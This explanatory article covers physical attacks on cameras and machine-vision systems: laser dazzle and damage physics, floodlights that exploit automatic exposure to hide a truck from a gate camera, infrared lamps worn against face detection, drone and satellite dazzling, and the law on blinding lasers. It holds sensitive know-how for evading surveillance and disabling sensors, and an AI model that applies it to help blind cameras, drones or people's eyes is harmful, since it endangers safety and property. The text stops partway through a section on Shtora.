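# Blinding and deceiving optical sensors: lasers, floodlights and visual disguises against machine vision

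## How a sensor turns light into a decision, and where it can be attacked

An optical sensor turns light into a signal. An ordinary camera records sunlight or lamplight reflected off objects, while a thermal imager records the infrared radiation that objects give off. A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the reflections take to return. People used to look at most camera images themselves, but software now reads many of them first. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) lists home security, mass surveillance, safety on building sites, retail and driving among the uses of such software.

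A digital input attack changes an image's pixel values after the camera has taken it and before the model receives it. A physical attack changes the scene or the light before the sensor records it, for example with paint or a strong lamp. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, makes the same distinction between altered pixel values and altered signals in the world.

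The steps between the light and the decision determine where a physical attack takes effect, and they are easiest to learn by following one image. Suppose a camera is watching a factory gate at dusk as a truck drives towards it with its headlamps on.

### From the scene to a number

The lens focuses light from the truck onto the image sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells called pixels. Real lenses scatter some of the light off their glass and metal parts, so the light from each point of the truck doesn't all land on one small spot on the chip, as it would with a perfect lens. *Estimation of Lens Stray Light*, a study of lasers shining into cameras, notes that the resulting pattern rarely resembles the textbook one in shape or size. The scattering hardly matters in dim light, but when a very bright source is in view, even a small fraction of stray light can outshine whatever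 is next to the source in the picture.

The European Machine Vision Association's Standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021), which sets out how to measure and compare cameras, describes what happens next. Photons strike a pixel during the exposure time, and a certain fraction of them release electrons, which collect as charge. A capacitor turns the charge into a voltage, an amplifier raises it, and a converter turns it into a whole number, the grey value. In a camera of this type, twice the light adds twice as much to the grey value.

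The line has an end. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Exposure HDR Imaging*, write the recorded value of a pixel as

min( Φ·Δt / g + I₀ + e , I_max )

where Φ is the light power that the pixel collects, Δt the exposure time, g a gain setting, I₀ the value for black, e the noise, and I_max the largest value that the sensor can record. Everything above I_max comes out as I_max. The glass of the headlamp and the chrome around it may differ tenfold in brightness and still get the same number.

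A pixel is saturated when it has collected all the charge it can hold and can no longer record differences in brightness. In practice, as EMVA points out, the converter normally reaches its top value somewhat before the pixel is full, so the picture clips a little early, with the same kind of loss. *Automatic Suppression of Intense Monochromatic Light in Electro-Optical Sensors* observes that small pixels generally hold less charge and so saturate more easily, and the consumer market has pushed makers towards small pixels for years.

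Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the faintest light that a sensor can record in one image. EMVA computes it by dividing the exposure at which a pixel saturates by the exposure at which the signal equals the noise. For example, a hypothetical pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and needs 5 to rise out of the noise has a dynamic range of 2,000 to 1. Natural scenes can exceed 100,000 to 1, according to *Smart Cameras* (2020), so a sensor with such pixels must lose detail in either the darkest parts, which turn black, or the brightest, which turn white. *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) gives the mouth of a tunnel and a low sun as everyday examples, and the same problem arises at the gate at dusk.

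### Exposure, readout and merging

Automatic exposure, the routine that sets how long the pixels collect light, determines which end of the brightness range is lost. Tedla, Yang and Brown (2023) describe the common method in *Examining Autoexposure for Challenging Scenes*. The routine compares the current frame's mean brightness with a fixed target. If the mean is twice the target, it halves the exposure time for the next frame.

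At the gate, the headlamps raise the mean brightness, so the camera shortens the next exposure and the body of the truck goes dark. A lamp can therefore hide parts of the scene that its light never reached. Many auto-exposure routines leave most of the saturated pixels out of the mean, which helps against a small bright lamp. This doesn't help when the scene's range of brightness exceeds the sensor's. It also doesn't remove the delay, because the routine sets each exposure from an earlier frame, so the setting is wrong when a lamp suddenly switches on.

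Tedla and colleagues built nine scenes in a dark room, with strong spotlights that moved or switched on and off in some of them, and had 33 people compare four exposure methods. Most preferred a method that gives extra weight to eye-catching regions. They judged how the video looked, not whether software could find the objects in it. An older paper, *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017), tested pedestrian detection on surveillance footage in which a bright sky led the standard exposure routine to underexpose the images.

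The chip then reads out its pixels. With a global shutter, all pixels collect light over the same interval. Most cheap and mid-priced cameras use CMOS chips (the type found in phones), which typically have a rolling shutter. It exposes and reads the rows one after another, so the bottom of the picture is captured slightly later than the top. As a result, fast objects look skewed, and lamps that flicker too fast for the eye to see leave bands. *RIFLE* (2025) deals with a harmless case, the dark and bright stripes in phone pictures of a display. The display's brightness pulses while the phone exposes its rows in turn, so each row records it at a different moment. With a rolling shutter, any light that varies within a single frame can leave such a pattern.

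Many cameras extend their limited dynamic range by merging exposures. A short exposure keeps detail in a truck's headlamps, a long one keeps detail in the shadows, and software combines the usable parts of each into one high-dynamic-range image. The method is vulnerable to movement, because if the truck advances between the first exposure and the last, it can leave ghosts in the merged image. Much of the literature that Tao and colleagues review is about removing these ghosts.

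Some automotive sensors instead put a large and a small light-collecting area in each pixel. *ISETHDR* (2024) simulated such a sensor in a driving scene. In the simulation, lens flare saturated large regions of the image from the large areas, but the image from the small areas kept contrast there. Combining the two made a motorcyclist easier to see and kept a deer visible in the dark part of the scene. Merging cannot recover detail where the least sensitive capture is also saturated.

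### From the image to an alarm

After further processing of colour and noise, the image goes to a detector, a model that marks objects in an image and gives each a confidence score. Developers train a detector on a large collection of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. The model starts with arbitrary internal settings and proposes boxes and names. A training program measures how far these are from the human ones, shifts every setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody gives the model a definition of a truck, so it learns whatever pixel patterns separated trucks from everything else in that collection, such as wheels, a boxy outline and perhaps the road underneath. This usually works on images like those in the collection. An image unlike them is called out of distribution. Training has not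 corrected the model's answers on such images, so it may miss the truck or call it something else with a high score.

A model of this kind also has no separate knowledge of optics. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* that models that estimate distance from a single image receive a streak created in the lens as ordinary pixel values and treat it as evidence about the scene. EMVA describes a milder version of this problem. A person can usually work well with a picture in which some pixels behave oddly, but some algorithms perform worse.

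The system then discards any finding that scores below a confidence threshold. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.6, a truck that scores 0.9 raises the alarm, but the same truck at 0.55 does not, even though the detector had more or less found it. An attacker who wants the machine to report nothing, which is called evasion, therefore doesn't need to make the truck look like something else. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, writing that lowering the model's confidence is enough where any wrong answer will do. The operator could respond by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

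The last step may be review by a person who, unlike an onlooker at the scene, sees only what the sensor recorded. In many systems, the reviewer checks the recording only after an alarm, so an attacker who evades automatic detection also avoids human review.

One wrong output does not necessarily determine the outcome, because the truck takes several seconds to reach the gate and the detector gets a new frame many times a second. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks against autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) insist that an error matters only if it survives the later stages, such as comparison with other sensors, and changes what the vehicle does. Many published success rates cover the detector alone, so they are not rates of accidents or break-ins.

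### Three families of attack

Surveys tend to sort physical attacks by where the attacker works. He and colleagues distinguish changes to the scene, light injected while the camera is running, and changes to the front of the camera. Asking what happens to the information in the chain is more useful for understanding why an attack works and what might stop it.

**Dazzle** is the loss of a sensor's image through too much light, and it ends when the light does. Permanent damage is much harder to cause. *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* puts the power density needed for dazzle several orders of magnitude below that needed to damage the chip. Saturated pixels hold no information about the truck, so no improvement to the detector can recover it from them.

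**A false signal** uses light to add or alter information. An attacker shapes or times the light so that the sensor records something that is not in the scene or misses something that is. The pixels still hold usable values, but those values are incorrect. An image projected onto a road sign also counts as a false signal, because the sign itself is unchanged and the image disappears when the projection stops.

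**A disguise** changes the appearance of an object or person so that a vision model misinterprets it. The sensor works properly and records an accurate image. The error occurs in the model, so a different model, or a person, may interpret the same image correctly.

### Four cases

*Fog* scatters light on its way to the lens, and the truck fades to grey. The image loses information, but fog is not dazzle, because no pixel has to saturate, and it is not an attack, because nobody has done anything to the camera. Zhang and colleagues note that fog degrades both LiDAR and attacks on LiDAR. Smoke released on purpose would be an attack but still not dazzle. Like a bag over the camera or paint on the lens, it blocks the view and falls outside all three families.

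When a truck's headlamp shines into the camera, it saturates the pixels on which its image falls. Stray light in the lens can wash out a wider area, and automatic exposure may darken the rest of the picture. The picture recovers when the truck turns away. This is called dazzle, and in this case it is probably an accident. The term describes the effect on the sensor, and whether it was also an attack depends on why the lamp was there.

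The same lamp can also produce a false signal when its light passes through a scratched lens or cover. A study by He and colleagues examined small scratches that have little effect in even light but spread a compact bright source into a streak across the image. They designed scratches to mislead distance estimates and tested the effect on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes. The models placed target vehicles up to 32% too near or 36% too far away. These maximum shifts came from scratches designed to cause them, not ordinary ones. Trials with real acrylic and glass covers also produced depth errors well above the normal fluctuation.

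*A sticker on the lens.* A translucent printed sticker is hard to classify because the attacker adds no light and never goes near the truck. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, put such attacks in a separate class, the disturbance of camera imaging. In its effect, the sticker creates a false signal, because it alters the light passing through it and the sensor records a pattern that is not in the scene. The attack is physical because it changes the light before any pixel records it. An opaque sticker only blocks the view, as the smoke does.

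When a truck painted with stripes stops at a gate, the camera's lens, pixels and exposure all work normally, and the image shows the truck accurately. The stripes are a disguise only if they make the detector fail to report the truck. The same truck can therefore be disguised against one model but not another, and it can stop being disguised when the developers retrain the model. A person at the gate would still see a truck, and would probably notice the stripes first. High-contrast stripes or shapes on a ship or vehicle are called dazzle paint, which is a misleading name because they don't blind anything.

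## Blinding a camera with a laser

A laser can blind the camera at the gate deliberately, and from much further away than a headlamp that does so by accident. This is called laser dazzle, and like any dazzle it ends when the light does. According to *Laser dazzling* (Steinvall, 2023), armed forces care about it because it threatens their own sights and guided weapons but can also protect them from weapons that steer by optical sensors.

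### Dazzle, damage and the human eye

A stronger beam can permanently destroy the pixels it hits. *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* describes the effects on an infrared imager as the energy rises. The pixels first saturate and then disturb their neighbours. At higher powers, dead points appear in the image, followed by dead lines and patches. By the stage the paper calls functional damage, a quarter of the image is permanently lost.

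Steinvall notes that damage generally takes a high-energy laser with short pulses. However, strong lasers at close range also cause damage outside the laboratory. *Laser blinding weapons*, a page on LaserPointerSafety.com, reports that beams at a light show damaged twelve video projectors that hung lower than they had in rehearsal, at a cost well into the hundreds of thousands of dollars. A direct beam into the lens can ruin a camera's sensor in the same way.

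A laser can also dazzle or injure the human eye, whose lens focuses the beam onto light-sensitive cells. Safety rules for people who work with lasers set a maximum exposure for the eye and give a method for calculating the distance at which the beam becomes safe. Ritt (2023), in *Laser Safety*, derives two corresponding limits for cameras, both expressed as irradiance (the power of the light per unit of area) at the front of the lens. The first is the level above which the laser damages the chip, and the second is the level at which it washes out a chosen part of the picture.

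Researchers grade eye dazzle by the angle the glare covers, from 2 degrees (very low) to 40 degrees (high). A camera's field of view changes with its lens, so Ritt instead divides the width of the washed-out spot by the longer side of the image sensor. At a value of 0.5, the spot is half as wide as the picture and covers about a quarter of its area in the common 4:3 format.

A fixed camera can't blink or turn away from a laser as a person can. But someone watching the camera's picture on a screen is safe from the beam, unlike a soldier looking through a glass telescope, because the screen never gets brighter than its own maximum.

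### From the laser to the lens

A bare light bulb shines in all directions, so at 100 metres its light covers an area of more than 125,000 square metres. A laser beam that starts very narrow and widens by one metre per kilometre is about 10 centimetres across at that distance. For the same power, it delivers about 16 million times as much light per unit of area. Headlamps and searchlights, which have reflectors, fall in between.

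With losses in the air included, Ritt's equations give the irradiance at the centre of the beam as

E(z) = 8 P₀ e^(−μz) / [π (d₀² + Φ²z²)]

where z is the distance from the laser, P₀ its power, d₀ the width of the beam where it leaves the laser, Φ the angle at which it spreads, and μ the rate at which the air removes light. Close to the laser, d₀ dominates and the irradiance hardly changes with distance. Further out, the beam widens in proportion to the distance, so doubling the distance quarters the irradiance. The beam in the example is a metre wide at one kilometre, and its irradiance there is about a hundredth of what it was at 100 metres.

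Haze weakens the beam further, by the factor e^(−μz). If it removes half of the light in the first kilometre, it removes half of the remainder in the second. Turbulence, the mixing of warmer and cooler air that makes the view shimmer over a hot road, bends the beam slightly and irregularly. Calculations of this kind represent turbulence as a wider beam, because the light both spreads and wanders over time. The irradiance at the lens can also fluctuate from moment to moment, so a camera near the limit may lose some frames and keep others. The War Zone's *Laser Dazzlers For Defending Tanks Against Marauding Drones Are An Untapped Countermeasure* adds smoke, cloud and rain to these effects, but argues that they matter less when a vehicle is defending itself against drones that are already close.

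A narrow beam is also hard to aim, because it has to stay on a lens that may be smaller than a coin and may be moving.

A laser's single wavelength helps the attacker because all of the power can be at a colour to which the sensor responds, while a white lamp spreads its power over many colours. However, the wavelength has to suit the sensor. A green laser that dazzles an ordinary camera doesn't dazzle a thermal imager, whose lens blocks visible light. A single wavelength is also easier to filter out, although *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* points out that lasers now come in nearly every visible colour and a fixed filter stops only certain bands.

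### Why the bright spot spreads

If its lens and chip were perfect, a camera hit by a distant laser would lose little more than the few pixels on which the laser's image falls.

Suppose instead that each pixel holds 10,000 electrons, as in the earlier example, and that the laser's image falls on a single pixel, for simplicity, with enough light to produce 100 million electrons during one exposure. That would fill the pixel 10,000 times over. If the lens scatters just one ten-thousandth as much light onto a pixel on the far side of the picture, where the truck is, that pixel also fills up and records the maximum value whatever the truck looks like.

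A hundred million electrons can fill at most 10,000 pixels, or one per cent of a one-megapixel chip. Whiting out the whole chip takes at least a hundred times as much light, and in practice considerably more, because scattered light is densest near the laser's image and much of it lands on pixels that are already full.

A shorter exposure helps only partly. If the camera cuts the exposure to a hundredth, the laser's image receives enough light to produce one million electrons, and a distant pixel fills up only if it receives a hundredth of that light. The washed-out area shrinks, but the camera also collects only a hundredth as much light from the truck, which may disappear into the noise.

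Some of the spreading comes from diffraction, the bending of light waves as they pass through an opening such as the lens aperture. Diffraction surrounds the central spot with faint rings. In Ritt's model, the average brightness of the rings falls with the cube of the distance from the centre, so they are an eighth as bright twice as far out. Light scattered by the surfaces of the glass fades more slowly. For Ritt's example lens, it is still more than a quarter as bright at twice the distance.

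Scatter therefore determines the size of any dazzled spot wider than about a tenth of the picture, and diffraction matters only for very small ones. Ritt calculates one such case, a spot four pixels wide, and says it would hardly hinder an operator. The same scatter value implies that a laser ten times as powerful makes a large spot about three and a half times as wide. Irradiance falls with the square of the distance, so halving a distant camera's distance from the laser roughly doubles the width of a large spot. The model leaves out reflections between the lens surfaces and scatter from the lens housing, both of which can spread the light further.

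The chip can also spread the glare. When a pixel is full, further electrons may spill into its neighbours, which is called blooming. In a CCD, an older type of chip that moves charge along columns of pixels to read it out, the spill tends to run along the column and leave a bright stripe across the picture. Most current cameras use CMOS chips, and *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* lists crosstalk between pixels and saturation of the full screen among their reactions to a laser. Pulsing light can cause a different failure by disrupting the merging of exposures, as *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) found using a flashing lamp.

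### Measuring dazzle

The simplest measure of dazzle is the number of saturated pixels, which researchers often convert into the diameter of a disc with the same area. In *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, Benoist and Schleijpen (2014) used a model to predict the saturated area from the irradiance at the lens, the way the lens spreads a point of light, the exposure time, and the size, efficiency and capacity of the pixels. They compared the model with tests in which a green laser dazzled CCD cameras. The model does not include the effects of the readout circuit.

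A count of lost pixels doesn't show whether the picture is still usable. Losing five per cent of it doesn't matter if the lost part is sky, but may make it useless if the lost part covers the truck's number plate. Durécu, Vasseur and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of laser-dazzling effects on TV cameras*, therefore measured what software could still recognise. They pointed a black-and-white CCD camera at a scene containing simple symbols, such as the letters N, H and E, and shone a pulsed green laser into it. A program looked for edges in the picture and calculated how closely each area matched a reference symbol. The researchers varied the energy and rate of the pulses and the position of the symbols relative to the laser spot.

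The program missed symbols that had been easy to recognise. It also reported many that weren't there, because the dazzle created false edges that resembled the reference symbol. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants the machine to report nothing, because a sudden increase in false detections may prompt a human reviewer to check the images, and the reviewer will probably recognise a laser spot at once.

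The program in the 2007 experiment compared edges with a template, and a modern detector might not mistake a diffraction ring for a letter. But few training sets contain many images of laser dazzle, so these images are likely to be out of distribution, and a modern detector's errors are hard to predict from that experiment. The program also missed symbols, and this result is more likely to apply to modern detectors, because no detector can recognize a symbol hidden by saturation.

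Later researchers have used other tasks. SPIE's *Optical Engineering article shows how to ‘dazzle them with brilliance’* describes a test in which software has to tell which way a triangle is pointing. The researchers used it alongside pixel counts to judge protection against dazzle. *Assessment of Shooting Performance Degradation by Laser Dazzling* (2023) tested people, recording shooters' scores and delays while varying the angle between laser and target, the target's contrast and the background light. The results scaled well with calculated visibility, and the researchers also compared them with a camera dazzled under similar conditions. Such tests are more informative than a pixel count, but each result applies only to the task tested, because a spot that hides small letters may leave a truck recognisable.

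### When damage comes first

*In-band low-power laser dazzle and pixel damage* (2018) describes an experiment in which a laser damaged a thermal imager before dazzling it significantly, the reverse of the usual order. The researchers shone an infrared laser into the imager from a few metres away and raised the power in steps, keeping it below a tenth of a watt. The imager was uncooled, the type that dominates land operations, and each pixel in such an imager is a tiny heat sensor rather than a store of electrons. The pixels under the laser spot saturated, and accumulated exposures of only a few seconds damaged them.

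This result seems to contradict the rule that dazzle takes far less light than damage. But that rule comes mainly from work on visible-light chips, and it is most reliable for the point at which the first pixels saturate. Damage begins at the brightest point of the focused spot, while dazzle over a large area depends on the faint light far from that point. If the pixels are fragile and the lens scatters little light, the brightest point can reach the damage level while most of the picture is still usable. This would explain the result, but the experiment didn't test the explanation, and Ritt does not guarantee that his equations hold at such long infrared wavelengths.

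A laser that only slightly disturbs a thermal imager's picture may still be damaging the sensor, and an owner who waits for it to stop may permanently lose pixels. An attacker who intends only a temporary effect could also cause permanent damage.

Ritt found that a camera very close to a laser can be safer than one a little further away, although moving away normally makes both cameras and eyes safer. When the beam is narrower than the lens opening, the lens cannot focus it as tightly, and the larger spot may stay below the damage level. He chose the figures in his example to make this effect visible. The inner edge of the danger zone was only metres from the laser, so he suggests calculating only the outer edge for outdoor work.

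### Drones

Many drones depend on cameras, and the pilot of a first-person-view drone may have only its live video to fly by. The War Zone argues that even a brief loss of the picture can make such a drone miss or crash, because it moves so fast in its final approach. Some drones also use optical sensors to hold their position, and blinding these might bring the drone down or trigger a fail-safe that sends it home. The article cites a 2019 case in which protesters in Chile aimed dozens of laser pointers at a police drone, which came down. The case suggests that lasers can disrupt a drone at close range, but nobody controlled the conditions or measured the light at the camera.

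In July 2026, the American laser company NUBURU announced results from a more orderly test. With Tekne, an Italian maker of special vehicles and electronics, it had shone lasers at the cameras of two types of drone in one of Tekne's halls, which limited the distance to about 100 metres. Some trials used a continuous beam and others a pulsed one, and the company reports that dazzle was effective in every configuration. In one of them, a drone was meant to detect and track a person, who came within about 20 metres undetected.

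These are a vendor's own results. Tekne's engineers took the measurements, and NUBURU was then seeking approval to buy 70 per cent of Tekne. The announcement omits the number of trials and the error rate, and leaves unclear whether software or a human pilot was looking for the approaching person. The company warns that the results came from controlled conditions, do not represent performance in a customer's surroundings and do not complete the product's qualification.

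NUBURU believes that the data can support calculations for distances of a kilometre and more. The beam equation does allow such calculations, but it also shows that the example beam loses about 99 per cent of its irradiance between 100 metres and one kilometre, even without haze. To make up for this, the laser would have to be a hundred times as powerful or its beam ten times as narrow, and a narrower beam is harder to keep on a moving drone. A camera also usually exposes for a shorter time in daylight than in a hall, so the same beam releases fewer electrons in each frame.

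Independent researchers have made more modest claims. In *Assessing laser dazzling effects on UAV cameras and collision avoidance*, Goyvaerts, Földes and colleagues (2024) dazzled commercially available drones in the laboratory and outdoors, in scenarios covering surveillance, attack and obstacle avoidance. In the field, they used a green laser mounted on a hand-held weapon frame or on a tripod that a person turned to follow the drone. They describe their findings as first results and report potential vulnerabilities, not complete suppression. Their work considers the effect of dazzling on flight as well as on images, because a drone that relies on cameras to avoid obstacles may fail to detect one.

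An earlier study, *Visible and near-infrared laser dazzling of CCD and CMOS cameras*, examined the cameras alone, including the wide-angle type common on very small drones. It varied the laser's wavelength, irradiance and angle of arrival. The angle matters because a defender can rarely stand directly in line with the drone's camera. A wide-angle lens keeps the laser in view for more of the flight, but the laser also has to wash out a wider scene.

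Commercial announcements don't always distinguish dazzling a sensor from damaging it. Mackenzie (2024), in *Laser-Powered Counter-Drone Solution Successfully Demonstrated*, reports on a laser that Electro Optic Systems showed at a Canadian test event for counter-drone prototypes. The company claims the laser can "degrade, deny, and destroy" the sensors on drones, but destroying a sensor goes beyond dazzling it in the ordinary sense. The War Zone also noted that a company photograph suggested a more powerful or more destructive device than the name "dazzler" implies.

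### Imaging satellites

A laser on the ground can also shine into the telescope of a satellite that is photographing the area. At 500 kilometres, the example beam would be half a kilometre wide and 25 million times weaker than at 100 metres, so a ground station needs a far narrower beam. It also has to track a target that crosses the sky in minutes. Turbulence is a particular problem because it bends the beam near the ground, and each small deflection grows over the rest of the path. However, the telescope collects light over a large opening, follows a predictable orbit, and has to point towards the place that somebody wants to hide, all of which make the attack easier.

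According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt, degrade or damage satellite sensors. The sheet also reports that Russia began deploying a laser called Peresvet in 2018, that five of its strategic missile divisions received it, and that it can hide missile deployments by blinding satellites. The Space Force is a military rival of both countries, and its sheet gives no case in which either one dazzled a satellite.

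Summaries of open-source assessments are more cautious. New Space Economy's *The Evolving Landscape of Global Counterspace Capabilities* summarises the 2024 edition of the Secure World Foundation's annual report on weapons against satellites, which is compiled from public information. The report describes the Russian system as one that "may be intended" for the sensors of imaging satellites. It lists at least five laser test sites in China, but there is little public information on whether any weapon is in service. The United States can probably dazzle imaging satellites too, but there is no sign that it has made this capability operational.

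The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), which covers 13 countries through the end of February 2026, finds that only non-destructive means have been used against space systems in active conflicts. It also reports that France and Germany have expressed interest in lasers for such purposes. New Space Economy's summary, *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026), lists directed-energy weapons, which include lasers, as being tested and potentially useful for dazzling, though few details are public.

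"Non-destructive" also covers radio jamming and cyberattacks, so the finding is not evidence that anyone has dazzled a satellite in a war. In *The Counterspace Surge*, Samson and Brett (2026) pick out the main developments from the report they edited. The hostile acts they list include false signals to Starlink terminals and cyberattacks on the space sector, but no use of a laser. They also give a reason why governments might prefer lasers to missiles. Dazzling a satellite creates no debris, while destructive tests have left 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

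A satellite's owner might not disclose a laser attack, because saying that it had spoiled a picture would tell the attacker that it worked. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence about whether such attacks have happened.

### What the law forbids

The main treaty is the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Laser blinding weapons* reproduces its first four articles. Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It also forbids transferring them to anyone. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, with a threshold of vision worse than 20/200 using both eyes.

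The prohibition does not apply to lasers used against sensors. It concerns permanent blindness in people, which excludes both damage to a camera and temporary dazzle, even of a person. Article 3 also states that the ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate military laser use, including use against optical equipment.

A laser aimed at a camera may also hit people's eyes, however. A beam aimed at a low-flying drone continues past it, and people may be standing behind the drone or much closer to the laser. A beam aimed at a tank's camera may also enter the glass sight beside it while a gunner is looking through it. Article 1 covers only the naked eye and eyes with corrective glasses or lenses, so it does not protect a soldier looking through a telescopic sight, even though the telescope can send more of the beam into the eye.

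Article 2 partly addresses this objection. It requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their forces. Engineering can also reduce the risk. In 2018 the U.S. Marine Corps ordered 1,653 weapon-mounted dazzlers that, according to the manufacturer, detect people or objects near the beam and reduce its power to protect eyes. These dazzlers were meant for use against people, so eye safety was the central requirement. Eye safety is harder to achieve with a weapon meant to damage distant sensors, because the beam is stronger closer to the laser.

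A state can get around a test based on what a weapon is designed to do by describing a laser as an anti-sensor weapon, even if everyone knows what it will do to soldiers' eyes. A ban on every laser able to blind would close that gap, but it would also cover rangefinders and the lasers that mark targets for guided weapons. The states chose the narrower rule, which still had some influence beyond its wording. *Laser blinding weapons* reports that the United States stopped developing its Laser Countermeasure System in October 1996 under pressure from opponents of blinding weapons.

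The same page quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which celebrated the Protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. It also quotes a 1997 CIA document that contradicts this. The document reports that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties during the war of 1980 to 1988, and concludes that Iraq used some of the lasers specifically to injure eyes.

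The Protocol applies to armed conflict, so national law covers somebody who shines a laser at a neighbour's camera. Statutes written for lasers mostly concern vehicles. The United Kingdom's Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it an offence to shine a laser towards a vehicle that is moving or ready to move, if the beam dazzles or distracts a person with control of it or is likely to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Because the offence depends on the beam's effect on a person, it doesn't easily cover blinding the cameras of a driverless car with nobody at the controls.

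In the United States, section 39A of Title 18 makes it a federal crime to knowingly aim a laser pointer at an aircraft or its flight path, punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that the beam dazzled anyone. The law covers only aircraft within federal jurisdiction, not cars or wall-mounted cameras.

General property law may be the only law that protects a fixed camera from lasers. In England and Wales, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly damage another person's property without lawful excuse. Burning out a camera's pixels clearly counts as damage, but it is less clear whether the offence covers dazzling a camera that works normally again as soon as the beam moves away.

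## Floodlights, flashing lamps and infrared lamps

An ordinary lamp, such as a floodlight or strong torch, can also dazzle the camera at the gate. It needs much less careful aim than a laser and can reach several cameras at once, but most of its light misses the lens. At 100 metres, a lamp with a beam 20 degrees wide lights a circle about 35 metres across, while the laser beam in the earlier example was 10 centimetres wide. For the same power, the lamp delivers less than 1/100,000 as much light per unit of area.

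Light from a lamp, unlike light from a laser, weakens with the square of the distance almost from the start. A torch delivers a hundredth as much light at 20 metres as it does at 2 metres. Makers of aircraft defences had this problem with infrared lamps that flashed in most directions at once, because little of the energy reached the approaching missile. Newer systems track the missile and aim a beam at it.

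A lamp is less likely than a laser to damage a camera, because a lens can focus a laser beam to a tiny, extremely intense spot but cannot make a lamp's image more intense than the lamp's own surface.

A white lamp is harder to filter out because a filter that blocked all its colours would also block the light the camera needs. Daylight is the best protection against a lamp, because the lamp adds little to the light the camera already receives.

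### Hiding a scene through automatic exposure

A lamp can hide a truck from a camera without shining into the lens or saturating many pixels. Suppose the gate camera records grey values from 0 to 255, in proportion to the light, and adjusts its exposure to keep the mean at 60. At dusk, the truck has a value of 40 and the road behind it 50. The ground close to the camera fills half the picture, and someone then floodlights that ground but not the truck.

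The lit ground is so bright that the exposure routine cuts the exposure to a tenth of its earlier value within a few frames. The ground settles at about 114, the dark half of the picture averages 6, and the mean returns to 60. But the truck now has a value of 4 and the road 5, a difference that a little noise can hide. No pixel is saturated, so counting saturated pixels would not reveal the loss. With a fixed exposure, the lit ground would have saturated, but the truck would have stayed visible.

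A flashing lamp makes this worse because the routine reacts late to each change in light. The routine may shorten the exposure just as the lamp goes off and lengthen it just as the lamp comes back on.

### Searchlights on tanks

Armed forces used lamps to dazzle people long before they had to counter cameras. In 1882, the Royal Navy shone searchlights at Alexandria to keep Egyptian gunners from manning their batteries. History of War's *Matilda CDL* traces the idea of blinding opponents with a rapidly flickering light to Commander de Thoren, a British naval officer of the First World War. He later developed it with the engineer Marcel Mitzakis, and they sold it to the War Office in 1937.

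The result was the Canal Defence Light, a searchlight in a tank turret, named to conceal its purpose. The beam left the turret through a slit about 5 centimetres wide and 61 centimetres tall, which made the lamp hard to shoot out. Its stated intensity of about 13 million candela gives about 13 lux at one kilometre. This is about 50 times as bright as a full moon but thousands of times weaker than direct sunlight, so the weapon was useful only at night. A shutter could flash the beam up to twice a second, which kept the enemy's eyes from adapting to light or darkness, much as a flashing lamp defeats automatic exposure.

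Five British and two American battalions trained with the Canal Defense Light, according to Tank and AFV News' *Tank Chats #14 Canal Defense Light* (2016), which reproduces a Tank Museum text. But neither army used it as intended, and only a few of the tanks that carried it helped cover the crossing of the Rhine. At Remagen, American troops used the lights to find and blind German swimmers who had come to mine a captured bridge.

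Secrecy was part of the reason, because commanders who didn't know about the light couldn't include it in their plans. *Armored Special Equipment*, a US Army review of the war in Europe by Holly, Brown and Brent, says that a negligible number of officers and men there were familiar with special armored equipment in general. The war therefore provides little evidence of how well a tank-mounted light would have dazzled defenders during an attack.

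### Infrared lamps worn against cameras

The silicon in ordinary camera chips responds to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Colour cameras normally have a filter that blocks it. Many security cameras move this filter aside at night and light the scene with their own infrared lamps. Somebody wearing small infrared lamps on a hat or glasses can then look fairly normal to an onlooker, while the camera records glare instead of a face.

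In the early 2010s, Isao Echizen of Japan's National Institute of Informatics and Seiichi Gohshi of Kogakuin University built goggles with infrared lamps to stop software from detecting the wearer's face. A later version needed no battery because it replaced the lamps with materials that reflect or absorb light. Other researchers used infrared light to change how face recognition software identifies a face that remains in view. Domeke and colleagues cite a 2018 example, *Invisible Mask* by Zhou, Tang and colleagues. The light alters the image of the face without wiping it out, so it is a false signal rather than dazzle.

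The camera's filter blocks most of a worn infrared lamp's light during the day, and the glare covers the face only from some directions. Anyone reviewing the recording will also see a glowing head, which is more conspicuous than an ordinary face even if nobody can identify the wearer.

### Shtora, a lamp that imitates a missile

Shtora-1, a Soviet system that entered service in the late 1980s, has two infrared lamps beside a tank's main gun. Their main purpose is to deceive sensors, although people often call them dazzlers.

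Infrared lamps work against a type of guided missile that carries a flare or lamp in its tail. The soldier who fires the missile keeps a sight on the target tank, while a sensor in the launcher follows the light and measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight. The launcher then sends steering corrections to the missile, often along a wire.

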